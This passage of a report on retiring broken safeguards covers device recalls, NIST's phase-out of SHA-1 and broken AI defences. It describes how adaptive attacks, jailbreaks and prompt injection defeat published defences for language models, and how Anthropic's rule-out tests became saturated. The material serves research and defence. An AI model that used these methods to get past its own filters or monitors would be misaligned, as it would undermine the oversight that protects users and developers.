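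Leaving B's pump on sale is sometimes reasonable. If A recalled its pump because of a misprinted label, the recall is no reason to doubt B's design. A may also have corrected the fault by the time C applies. But if B copied the faulty alarm, the FDA cleared B's pump by comparing it with an unsafe one. A developer takes a similar risk if its safety case for a new AI model depends on the model's similarity to an earlier one it judged safe.

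Kadakia and colleagues' *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined how often devices with serious recalls are related in this way. It covered 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices that the study identified predicates for, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The study also found that 104 of the 156 devices had served as predicates for a total of 265 new devices. For 50 of those 104 (48%), at least one of the new devices also had a Class I recall.

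Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

This was an observational study, so it cannot show that relying on a recalled predicate caused the later recalls. In GAO's data, anaesthesia, heart and general hospital devices accounted for 75% of Class I recalls, and orthopaedic devices for only 1%. The predicate for a new ventilator will usually be another ventilator, and both may be prone to Class I recalls because a faulty ventilator can kill. Matching reduces this problem only if the control devices are similarly dangerous. The FDA may also look harder at devices related to recalled ones and so find more faults. The study counted recalls rather than injuries, and two related devices can have Class I recalls for different defects. The 44% figure comes only from devices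 that had Class I recalls, so it does not show how often other devices have recalled predicates.

Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, the difference is more than threefold. That is a good reason to re-examine later devices when their predicate has a Class I recall, though not to recall them all automatically. Joseph Ross of Yale told Medical Xpress (2023) that Congress would have to act to stop manufacturers from using recalled predicates. Another study in the same issue of JAMA found that devices with several predicates also had more recalls. One of the researchers, Pinar Karaca-Mandic, nevertheless defended the 510(k) route in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023). She said it encourages innovation and competition, and suggested that more guidance from regulators could make it safer.

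### Why nobody can recall a published method

A recall works only if people can identify the product, someone knows who has it, someone has a duty to act, and someone checks that customers followed the instructions. Device recalls meet all four conditions in principle, even if the customer lists contain errors and the FDA skips many of the checks.

A published safety technique lacks most of what a product recall depends on. Suppose researchers publish a design for a filter that blocks jailbreaks, and several companies build it into their products. A year later, someone finds a way past it. The original paper identifies the design, but the companies have probably adapted it, and they would need to test their own versions to find out which share the weakness. Nobody has a list of these companies, because anyone can use a published design without telling the researchers. Citations would miss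 some of them, since a company can use the filter without publishing anything about it. The researchers normally have no duty to warn users and no power to make them act, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies have replaced the filter.

A finished AI product is easier to recall. A company that runs a model on its own servers can reach every copy, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5. It could also record which of its products and safety cases rely on each published technique. When someone breaks a technique, the company would know which products to re-examine, much as a device manufacturer knows which hospitals to contact.

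## How the hash function SHA-1 was retired

Cryptographers also depend on published methods that nobody can take back, but they have retired some of them on a schedule. One example is SHA-1, a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short string called a hash. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made it a federal standard in 1995, and it was the usual choice worldwide for nearly two decades. Researchers announced a serious attack on it in 2005. NIST plans to finish retiring it by the end of 2030.

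### Hashes, collisions and signatures

A SHA-1 hash is always 160 bits long, whether the message is one word or a whole film. Even a small change to the message produces a very different hash, so someone who knows a file's hash can check whether anybody has tampered with the file. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than hashes, but they do no harm as long as nobody can find one.

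Digital signatures depend on it being hard to find a collision, meaning two documents with the same hash. To sign an electronic contract, the signer's software computes the contract's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with a matching public key. Because the signature covers only the hash, it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. A fraudster could prepare two colliding contracts, one for $1,000 and one for $100,000, get the victim to sign the $1,000 contract, and attach the signature to the other. According to *Transitions*, NIST's guidance on replacing weak algorithms (Barker and Roginsky, 2011), a fraudster without the secret key needs a collision to do this. The same trick threatens website certificates, the signed documents that browsers use to recognise genuine sites.

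If a hash function has no weakness, the quickest way to find a collision is to hash many messages and look for two with the same hash. SHA-1 has 2^160 possible hashes. Among 2^80 messages there are about 2^159 pairs, which gives a fair chance that some pair will share a hash. Finding a SHA-1 collision should therefore have taken about 2^80 hash computations.

Finding a message that matches one particular hash, which cryptographers call a pre-image attack, is much harder than finding a collision and should take about 2^160 computations. A forger needs a pre-image attack to replace a contract that other people have written and signed, but needs only a collision if he drafts both contracts himself.

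### The attacks from 2005 to 2020

In 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu showed how to find a SHA-1 collision with about 2^69 computations. That was about 2,000 times fewer than it should have taken, but still so many that nobody produced a collision for more than a decade. Later researchers reduced the number further and used graphics processors (GPUs), which became cheaper and faster.

| Year | Attack | Computations | Cost |
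|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Collision, in theory only | 2^69 | Too high for anyone to try |
| 2015 | Collision in SHA-1's inner function | 2^57.5 | 10 days on 64 GPUs |
| 2017 | First public collision | 2^64.7 | Roughly $125,000 at 2020 prices |
| 2020 | Improved method for a collision | 2^61.2 | $11,000 (estimate) |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | $75,000 paid; $45,000 estimated for a repeat |

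The 2017 dollar figure scales up the 2020 estimate of $11,000, because the older method took about eleven times as much work. The computation counts are only roughly comparable, because the later ones reflect how fast a GPU does each kind of work.

*Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015) describes its result as the first practical break of all 80 steps. The result was a warning but not yet a usable attack, because the researchers had chosen the starting values, which SHA-1 fixes in advance. The collision in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017) did not have this limitation, but it was still awkward to exploit. In an ordinary collision, the attacker has little control over where the two messages differ, so a fraudster could not simply type a different price into each one.

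A chosen-prefix collision removes this difficulty. The attacker starts with any two texts and computes an ending for each that gives both the same hash. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, produced the first such collision for SHA-1 using 900 rented GPUs for two months. They used it against PGP, a system in which people vouch for each other's identity by signing each other's keys. They made two keys with colliding identity certificates, one in a victim's name and one with the attacker's name and picture. Anyone who checked the attacker's identity and signed the attacker's key would unknowingly vouch for the key in the victim's name too. The attacker controlled both keys and could then sign documents as the victim.

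Adding another hash function would not have made SHA-1 safe if that function was also weak. Leurent and Peyrin calculated that an attack on SHA-1 combined with MD5, an older function for which the same kinds of attack had been practical since 2009, would cost about $720,000. The combined hash is 288 bits long, and finding a collision in a sound function of that length should take about 2^144 computations. In their attack, the attacker makes one chosen-prefix collision and then 64 ordinary SHA-1 collisions in a row. Each of the 64 provides two interchangeable pieces of text, so the attacker can assemble 2^64 messages with the same SHA-1 hash. Two of those messages will probably have the same MD5 hash as well. Adding MD5 made a chosen-prefix collision about sixteen times as expensive, a useful increase but far smaller than the length of the combined hash suggests.

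### NIST's instructions and the browsers' cut-off

On 15 March 2006, NIST first told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures, and for anything else that required collision resistance, as soon as practical. After 2010, they had to use SHA-2, a newer family of hash functions, for those purposes. They could still use SHA-1 for a few purposes that did not depend on collision resistance, such as generating random numbers.

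In January 2011 Barker and Roginsky extended the deadline, giving agencies until the end of 2013 to stop making SHA-1 signatures, provided that they accepted the risk. Barker and Roginsky advised against signing certificates with SHA-1 even during that period. They justified a parallel extension for short signature keys on the grounds that researchers had been slower than expected to break such keys and that widely used protocols still required them. That argument did not apply to SHA-1, and they thought it quite likely that attackers would be able to produce SHA-1 collisions in the foreseeable future.

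NIST's guidance binds only federal agencies, and other organisations follow it voluntarily. On the web, the decision lay mainly with browser makers and with certificate authorities, the organisations that sign website certificates. According to SecurityWeek, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla took steps to abandon SHA-1, and certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017. However, Leurent and Peyrin reported in 2020 that people could still buy one from a trusted authority. By then web browsers rejected such certificates, but many email programs accepted them.

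On 15 December 2022 NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 for all remaining uses by 31 December 2030, citing increasingly severe attacks. After that date the federal government will not buy cryptographic modules (components that carry out encryption and related tasks) that still use SHA-1. NIST gave manufacturers eight years' notice. It has to validate every module that agencies use, and it warned of a backlog near the deadline. In March 2023 NIST decided to delete SHA-1 from the federal standard, though it had not yet begun work on the revised text (NIST, 2023).

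### One algorithm with several statuses

NIST does not give SHA-1 a single grade. Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, define four statuses, which can apply to different uses of the same algorithm:

- **Acceptable:** there is no known security risk if users follow the guidance.
- **Deprecated:** people may still use the algorithm but must accept some risk.
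- **Disallowed:** people may no longer use it to protect data in the stated way.
- **Legacy use:** people may use it only on data that somebody has already protected, for example to check an old signature.

Deprecating an algorithm lowers its status, and disallowing it withdraws it from one use. The table shows how SHA-1's statuses have changed. The dates for uses other than signatures come from a 2024 draft, and NIST may still change them.

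| Use of SHA-1 | To end of 2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making new signatures | Acceptable | Deprecated | Disallowed, with some exceptions | Disallowed |
| Checking existing signatures | Acceptable | Legacy use | Legacy use | Legacy use |
| New protection that does not need collision resistance | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable at first; deprecated under the draft | Disallowed |

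In 2019, an agency could not normally sign a new document with SHA-1 but could use it to check a signature from 2009. It could also use SHA-1 in HMAC, which confirms that a message came from somebody who shares a secret key. HMAC does not depend on collision resistance, and nobody had found a practical attack on SHA-1's other security properties. According to *Practical Free-Start Collision Attacks on 76-step SHA-1* (2015), the best theoretical pre-image attacks reached only 62 of SHA-1's 80 steps.

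Legacy use needs care because a forger can make a SHA-1 signature today and backdate it. In their draft revised guidance, Barker and Roginsky (2024) want software to treat data with only legacy protection as no more trustworthy than unprotected data. Software should normally treat an old signature as invalid, even if it passes the check, unless other evidence, such as log files, shows that nobody has altered the signed data. The owner of an important document can avoid this problem by adding a timestamp and a stronger signature while the old signature is still good.

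Giving SHA-1 a different status for different uses can confuse people. In *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, Goldman (2026) noticed SHA-1 on a list of approved algorithms and asked on a mailing list whether it was really approved. Another member replied that it was, for uses that depend on resistance to pre-image attacks. Someone who knows only that SHA-1 is "approved" or "broken" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a particular system.

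### What the dated demotion achieved

NIST told agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 more than ten years before anyone published a collision, and its ban took effect about three years before. Agencies that met even the later deadline had largely stopped making SHA-1 signatures by the time forgers could exploit them. NIST could act early because cryptographers had a precise standard for SHA-1, which was that finding a collision should take about 2^80 operations. An attack that needed only 2^69 was clear evidence of failure, even though nobody could yet carry it out. Attackers break AI defences too, but the developers of those defences seldom have such an exact standard.

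Dividing the uses also saved work, because agencies could replace SHA-1 first in signatures, where the danger was greatest, and leave it in HMAC for years. How much NIST's dates contributed to the wider decline of SHA-1 is less clear. Leurent and Peyrin found that its use had fallen significantly by 2020, but browsers probably caused much of the decline on the web, because website owners who could ignore NIST's advice still needed certificates that browsers would accept.

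Other systems lagged by years. The 2017 paper attributes much of the industry's reluctance to the belief that finding a collision was impractical. Leurent and Peyrin add that ordinary collisions are hard to exploit and that replacing an algorithm is expensive. These were good reasons to think that an attack was not imminent, but they did not justify delay, because replacement takes years. Organisations that waited for the first public collision, in 2017, had only about three years before researchers demonstrated the more dangerous kind.

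A user often cannot abandon an algorithm alone. Someone who signs with SHA-2 needs recipients whose software can check SHA-2 signatures, so developers tend to support both SHA-1 and SHA-2 for a while. As long as they do, an attacker who intercepts a connection may be able to force both sides back to SHA-1. Leurent and Peyrin warned that this made SHA-1 dangerous in secure internet connections even though only a few per cent still used it. Retiring SHA-1 therefore meant making software reject SHA-1 signatures, as well as asking people to stop creating them.

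Some organisations also kept using SHA-1 for some purposes after dropping it for others. In *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, a Mozilla discussion from 2025 or later, a developer mentioned that Mozilla had still been signing browser extensions with SHA-1. Mozilla's software had already stopped accepting SHA-1 signatures on certificates, but Firefox needed a special override to accept them on extensions.

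### The value of a ready successor

NIST had already approved SHA-2 when it told agencies to stop signing with SHA-1, so it could name the replacement in the same announcement. The makers of Makena could argue that withdrawing the drug would leave patients with no approved alternative, but nobody could make that argument for SHA-1. NIST also held a competition for another hash function, which led to SHA-3, published in 2015. It told agencies they did not need to move from SHA-2 to SHA-3, so SHA-3 served mainly as a backup.

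A spare hash function is most useful if it does not share the weaknesses of the one it might replace. SHA-1's designers drew heavily on MD5, and the chosen-prefix attack on SHA-1 reused part of an earlier attack on MD5. SHA-3 has a different internal structure, which reduces the risk that one discovery will break every approved hash function.

SHA-2 was available throughout the long delay, so having a successor does not guarantee a quick replacement. But setting a deadline is difficult without a successor. In 2019 Barker and Roginsky warned that large quantum computers would threaten the signature algorithms that NIST had approved. NIST was still choosing replacements, so they gave no dates and encouraged developers to build systems whose algorithms would be easy to swap. By October 2024 NIST had published its first quantum-resistant standards and was drawing up a schedule for switching to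 them.

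## What happened to published AI defences after they were broken

Researchers have published many defences against attacks on AI models, and other researchers have broken many of them. No standards body sets a date for retiring a broken defence the way NIST did for SHA-1. What people believe about a defence depends mostly on which later papers they happen to read.

### Adversarial inputs and adaptive attacks

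An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly so that an AI model gets it wrong. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) shows two pictures of a car that a person would recognise equally easily, but a neural network labels one a car and the other a cat. Similar alterations might cause a driverless car to miss another vehicle, or a bank's software to read a larger sum than the one written on a cheque.

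Let C(x) be the label the model gives to an image x. An attacker who wants the label t looks for an image x′ very close to x with C(x′) = t. "Close" might mean that few pixels differ, or that no pixel differs by much. To find x′, the attacker usually follows the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker alters the pixels that most affect the output, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

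A defence may stop this search by making the model harder to fool, or it may only spoil the gradient, so that the search fails even though adversarial images still exist. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. Existing attacks fail in both cases, so they cannot be used alone to tell the two apart. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after studying the defence, is more informative. If the defence adds random noise, for example, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

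### Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2022

Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in November 2015. A network that classifies images gives each possible label a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. If two labels have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73% at T = 1 but only 50.2% at T = 100.

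To use the defence, a developer trains one network at a high temperature and then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities. A handwritten seven might carry the label "80% seven, 20% one" instead of "seven". The developer then sets the temperature back to 1 and deploys the second network. Papernot and colleagues expected its output to change more smoothly, so that small alterations to an image would have less effect.

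"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reported that distillation cut an existing attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a set of small colour photographs. It also reported that distillation could shrink the gradients used to create such attacks by a factor of 10^30.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that a slightly modified version of the same attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of the digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They concluded that distillation gave no more protection against such attacks than having no defence.

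Carlini and Wagner also worked out why the original attack had failed. A network trained at T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by 100. The average size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Once the developer sets T back to 1, these scores give probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1. In the example with two labels, scores of 200 and 100 would put the first label so near to 100% that altering a pixel would make no visible difference. This left the attack almost no gradient to follow, although images that fooled the network still existed. When they divided the scores by 100 again and made two other small changes, the attack worked.

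*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published in August 2016, introduced three attacks stronger than previous ones. They succeeded on every image tried, with or without defensive distillation. The paper urged designers to test any new defence against these attacks before trusting it.

The defence's designers did not concede at once. Papernot and McDaniel's report *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, dated 19 July 2016, showed that distillation also cut the success rate of a second known attack from 88% to less than 1.5%. The report does not cite Carlini and Wagner, and it did not answer their result, because this attack also took no account of the defence.

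Ten months after defensive distillation was broken, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could evade it. They gave gradient masking as one reason, and another was that an attacker could find adversarial images on an undefended copy of the network and use them on the distilled one. They proposed a repaired version that could assign a doubtful image to an extra "outlier" class. It classified 97.28% of ordinary digits correctly, against 98.41% for an undefended network, and resisted many attacks, though one could still succeed. They called their evaluation preliminary.

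Later papers treated distillation in different ways. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) described it separately because it was popular, and reported only that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against it. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), accepted that distillation did not make networks much more robust but still recommended it as a direction for research. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) found that much simpler attacks could also defeat it. *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) called it "another powerful method" and described Carlini and Wagner's findings a few sentences later. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) listed it among the countermeasures and included its failure and the attempted repair.

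The five papers show that a reader could still come across distillation as a recommended defence more than three years after it was broken, but they are too few to show how many people kept relying on it. The abstract of the 2015 paper still gives the original attack success rate of less than 0.5%.

### Three reviews of published defences

Distillation's failure was fairly typical. Three later reviews tested groups of defences with adaptive attacks, and Nicholas Carlini worked on all three.

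Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except two that came with mathematical proofs. The researchers evaluated each against the kind of attacker its developers said it could resist, using approximations where a defence disrupted the gradient and averages where it added randomness. Six of the nine failed completely and one partly.

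The two defences whose claims held up both relied on adversarial training, in which a developer generates adversarial images and trains the network to classify them correctly. One still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. The other classified only 15% correctly, even against smaller alterations, but its designers had claimed only 16%. Athalye and colleagues attributed this modest claim to proper testing with a strong attack.

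Some designers replied privately. One group said its method was for detecting adversarial images and was never meant as a defence. Another group thought its method might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it processed each image.

The review contained a mistake. Only four of the nine defences had complete public code, so the reviewers had to rebuild others. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Carlini, 2020), Carlini took sole responsibility for rebuilding one of them incorrectly. The original attack did not work on the correct version, but a slightly adapted one reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.1%. The review's verdict was therefore right, but part of the evidence for it was wrong for more than two years. Carlini could correct the mistake because both sides had released their code by then.

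By 2020 most designers had taken the advice about testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They tested thirteen defences accepted at major conferences, choosing only one where several used the same idea, and reported every result. All thirteen were much weaker than their designers had claimed. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

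One of the thirteen defences kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, to make the gradient useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a usable gradient by averaging over thousands of slightly altered copies of each image. Another defence looked for images whose scores changed suspiciously when it added noise. Tramèr's team defeated it with adversarial images whose scores resembled those of ordinary ones.

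Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper and offered to share code or examples. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not answer. Tramèr's team claimed only that nobody had yet tested the underlying ideas well enough to show that they helped, not that the ideas were worthless.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, turned to twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email. The reviewers picked well-known defences of different kinds:

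- instructions that remind the model of its real task
- extra training on examples of attacks
- separate filters that look for malicious text
- hidden checks that the attacker supposedly does not know about

For each defence, researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used another language model to propose and improve prompts, and over 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. Original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. PIGuard, a filter, did better than the other filters but still let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

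The table compares earlier results with those of the adaptive attacks. The figures come from different tests, so they do not rank the defences.

| Review | Defence | What the figure measures | Earlier result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Images still classified correctly | 80% | 30% |
| Athalye and colleagues | PixelDefend | Images still classified correctly | 46% | 9% |
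| Tramèr and colleagues | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Images still classified correctly | 50% | 0.16% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | The Odds are Odd | Adversarial images detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | Attacks that succeed | 2% | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting | Attacks that succeed | As low as 1% | Over 95% |

Adding thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training left networks less robust than adversarial training alone.

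Chawin Sitawarin, one of the reviewers in 2025, had helped design StruQ, one of the twelve defences reviewed. The reviewers' attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried. Sitawarin's involvement makes it hard to dismiss the review as the work of rivals.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. A 95% success rate in their tests therefore does not mean that 95% of real attackers would succeed. They thought filters were still worth having against unsophisticated attackers, so their results justify relying less on filters but not removing them.

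### Follow-ups in 2026

In April 2026, *Beyond Pattern Matching* still listed the 2025 review's submission as pending. But the same paper describes an earlier, separate study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. The general finding therefore does not depend on one group's work.

Other researchers have since retested some of the twelve defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON (one of the defences with a hidden check) stopped most attacks from a fixed list, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reported. The difference between the fixed and adaptive results may still be overstated, because the fixed list covered 420 cases, while the adaptive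 attacks covered 40 that the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset. Eight months after the review, researchers were still using these defences as points of comparison, but they also tested them adaptively.

Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, has also been broken. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against it, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another team that did the same on both released models after changing three things in the attack Circuit Breakers' designers had used. The paper treats adaptive testing as a condition for any credible claim about safety. It breaks a different published defence, JBShield, and then tests its own replacement adaptively.

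Some protections may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences in over 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is consistent with the failure of the filters in the 2025 review, because looking for a few known secrets in an answer is much easier than recognising every malicious instruction.

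*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is more cautious about a newer group of defences, which check an AI agent's actions instead of the text it reads. It sets out a protocol for testing them against an attacker who knows their rules. Until they pass a strong test of this kind, their low published failure rates deserve the same suspicion as those of earlier defences.

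### Whether anyone updated the record

After a published defence is broken, its designers can correct the paper, put a warning on the code or write to the people who use it. The three reviews are poor evidence of whether designers did so, because the reviewers wrote them when the attacks were new. Tramèr and colleagues received twelve acknowledgements and recorded them in their own paper, where someone who has found only the original defence will not see them.

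Designers sometimes respond to a break by changing the code. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) describes attacking Sabre, a defence that a major security conference had accepted for 2024. He found a mistake in the designers' test code, and after he corrected one line, the share of images that Sabre classified correctly under attack fell to zero. The designers added a new component, and he broke the new version by changing another line. They revised the code twice more, and each time he broke it with a tiny change. Quick repairs are welcome, but after these the defence was not quite the one in the accepted paper. Anyone who read that Sabre was "fixed" would need to know which version that meant and whether an outsider had attacked it since.

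RobustBench comes closer to a public record of how well defences hold up. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field. The leaderboard scores models against the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, so a weak defence can no longer look strong because its designers chose an easy test. Developers can also compare today's best models with older ones.

The record is only partial. A fixed collection of attacks can miss the one that would break a particular defence, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Reviewers of *RobustBench* (2020) prompted its creators to give a more balanced account of standardised and adaptive attacks. A good score therefore means that a defence has survived a decent test so far. RobustBench also needs designers' permission to include their models in its library. If a defence is missing,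 a reader cannot tell whether it failed, its designers declined or nobody entered it. *VanillaBench* adds that the leaderboard leaves out undefended models, which hides how much accuracy the defended ones lose on normal images.

A similar leaderboard for language models would be harder to build. Nasr and colleagues found no common test for the twelve defences and had to follow each one's original procedure. The most effective attackers in their study were people, and running the same test on every new entry would cost more with people than with a program.

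### OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text

OpenAI withdrew one of its tools much more plainly. On 31 January 2023 it released a free classifier meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It hoped such tools would help counter automated disinformation and student cheating.

OpenAI's announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and users could evade it by editing. OpenAI warned people not to base decisions mainly on the classifier.

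Those error rates make a flag weak evidence. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 900 written by students themselves and 100 written with AI. At the published rates, the classifier would correctly flag 26 essays and wrongly flag 81, so about three out of four accused students would be innocent. The rates on ordinary essays may have been different, but a teacher had no way to know.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after the launch, because of its "low rate of accuracy". It gave no new figures, so it is unclear whether the tool had done worse in use than in testing or OpenAI had decided the original figures were not good enough. It said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from.

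Like Fable 5, the classifier ran on its developer's own systems, so OpenAI could end all use of it at once. OpenAI explained the withdrawal on the page that had announced the tool, so anyone who looked up the original claim would see the explanation too.

OpenAI did little to reach people who had already used the classifier. MediaPost's *OpenAI Text Classifier Shuttered Based On Low Accuracy Rate* noted that the explanation appeared only on the old post, not in a new announcement. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*, the tool's page showed a "Page Not Found" message. The explanation included no advice for teachers about students they had already accused.

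Other companies' detectors stayed in use. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that universities had embraced such tools, and that Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. OpenAI's poor results were a good reason for universities to ask for the error rates of Turnitin's detector, though they did not prove that it was equally bad.

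## Tests that stopped ruling out danger in newer models

Many tests of dangerous abilities can no longer rule out danger because newer models pass them, whereas OpenAI's text classifier was inaccurate from the day of its release.

### How a rule-out test works and when it expires

A rule-out test supports a short argument:

1. Any model that can do the dangerous task can also do an easier proxy task.
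2. This model cannot do the proxy task.
3. So this model cannot do the dangerous task.

Suppose the danger is that a model could break into a hospital's network without help, and the proxy is a set of exercises for student hackers. A model that fails the exercises will not be able to break into the network, so failing them rules out the danger. When a later model solves the exercises, they no longer rule out the danger for that model. It may still be unable to break into the hospital's network, because real networks have defenders, which the exercises lack.

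According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, most of the company's tests for catastrophic risks are rule-out tests. Anthropic also has "rule-in" tests, which are harder and can provide evidence of danger. Some tests have a threshold for each. On a set of long virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% rules out the capability being tested, a score above 80% counts as evidence for it, and a score in between calls for more investigation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement after considering all the evidence.

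The first two steps of the argument can also be wrong from the start, if a model could do harm without the proxy skill or failed the proxy test only because the testers gave it poor tools. The developer should then reopen earlier decisions that relied on the test. It need not do so if the test was sound for older models and only stopped ruling out danger in newer ones.

### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

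In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had been under ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it also had to apply ASL-3 if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

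Anthropic had been able to rule out that danger for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore added filters that check prompts and answers for help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One of them limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the model.

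Unresolved doubt thus counted against Opus 4, as it does under Barrett and colleagues' method for safety cases. Anthropic could still relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It had no reason to reopen the decision on Sonnet 3.7, because a newer model's success does not make an older model more capable.

### A staff survey in place of tests

By February 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. One of its capability thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests based on research and engineering tasks to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 reached the cutoffs on most of them.

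| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times (best result with standard tools); 427 times (experimental tools) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| A set of small research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.6124 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | Error of 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 65.83% |

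Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out. Anthropic judged most of these tests saturated and expected to stop using them. Opus 4.6 fell short on the forecasting and compiler tasks. If each task were necessary for the job, one failure would be enough to rule out AI R&D-4, but a researcher can be good at the job without ever writing a compiler. Anthropic did not base its conclusion on those failures.

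Better tools more than doubled the same model's performance, from 190 to 427, so an older model that failed with standard tools might have passed with better ones. That would be a reason to retest older models still in use.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it recorded the result as none out of 16. Staff also said the model had trouble managing week-long tasks and revising its plans in response to new information.

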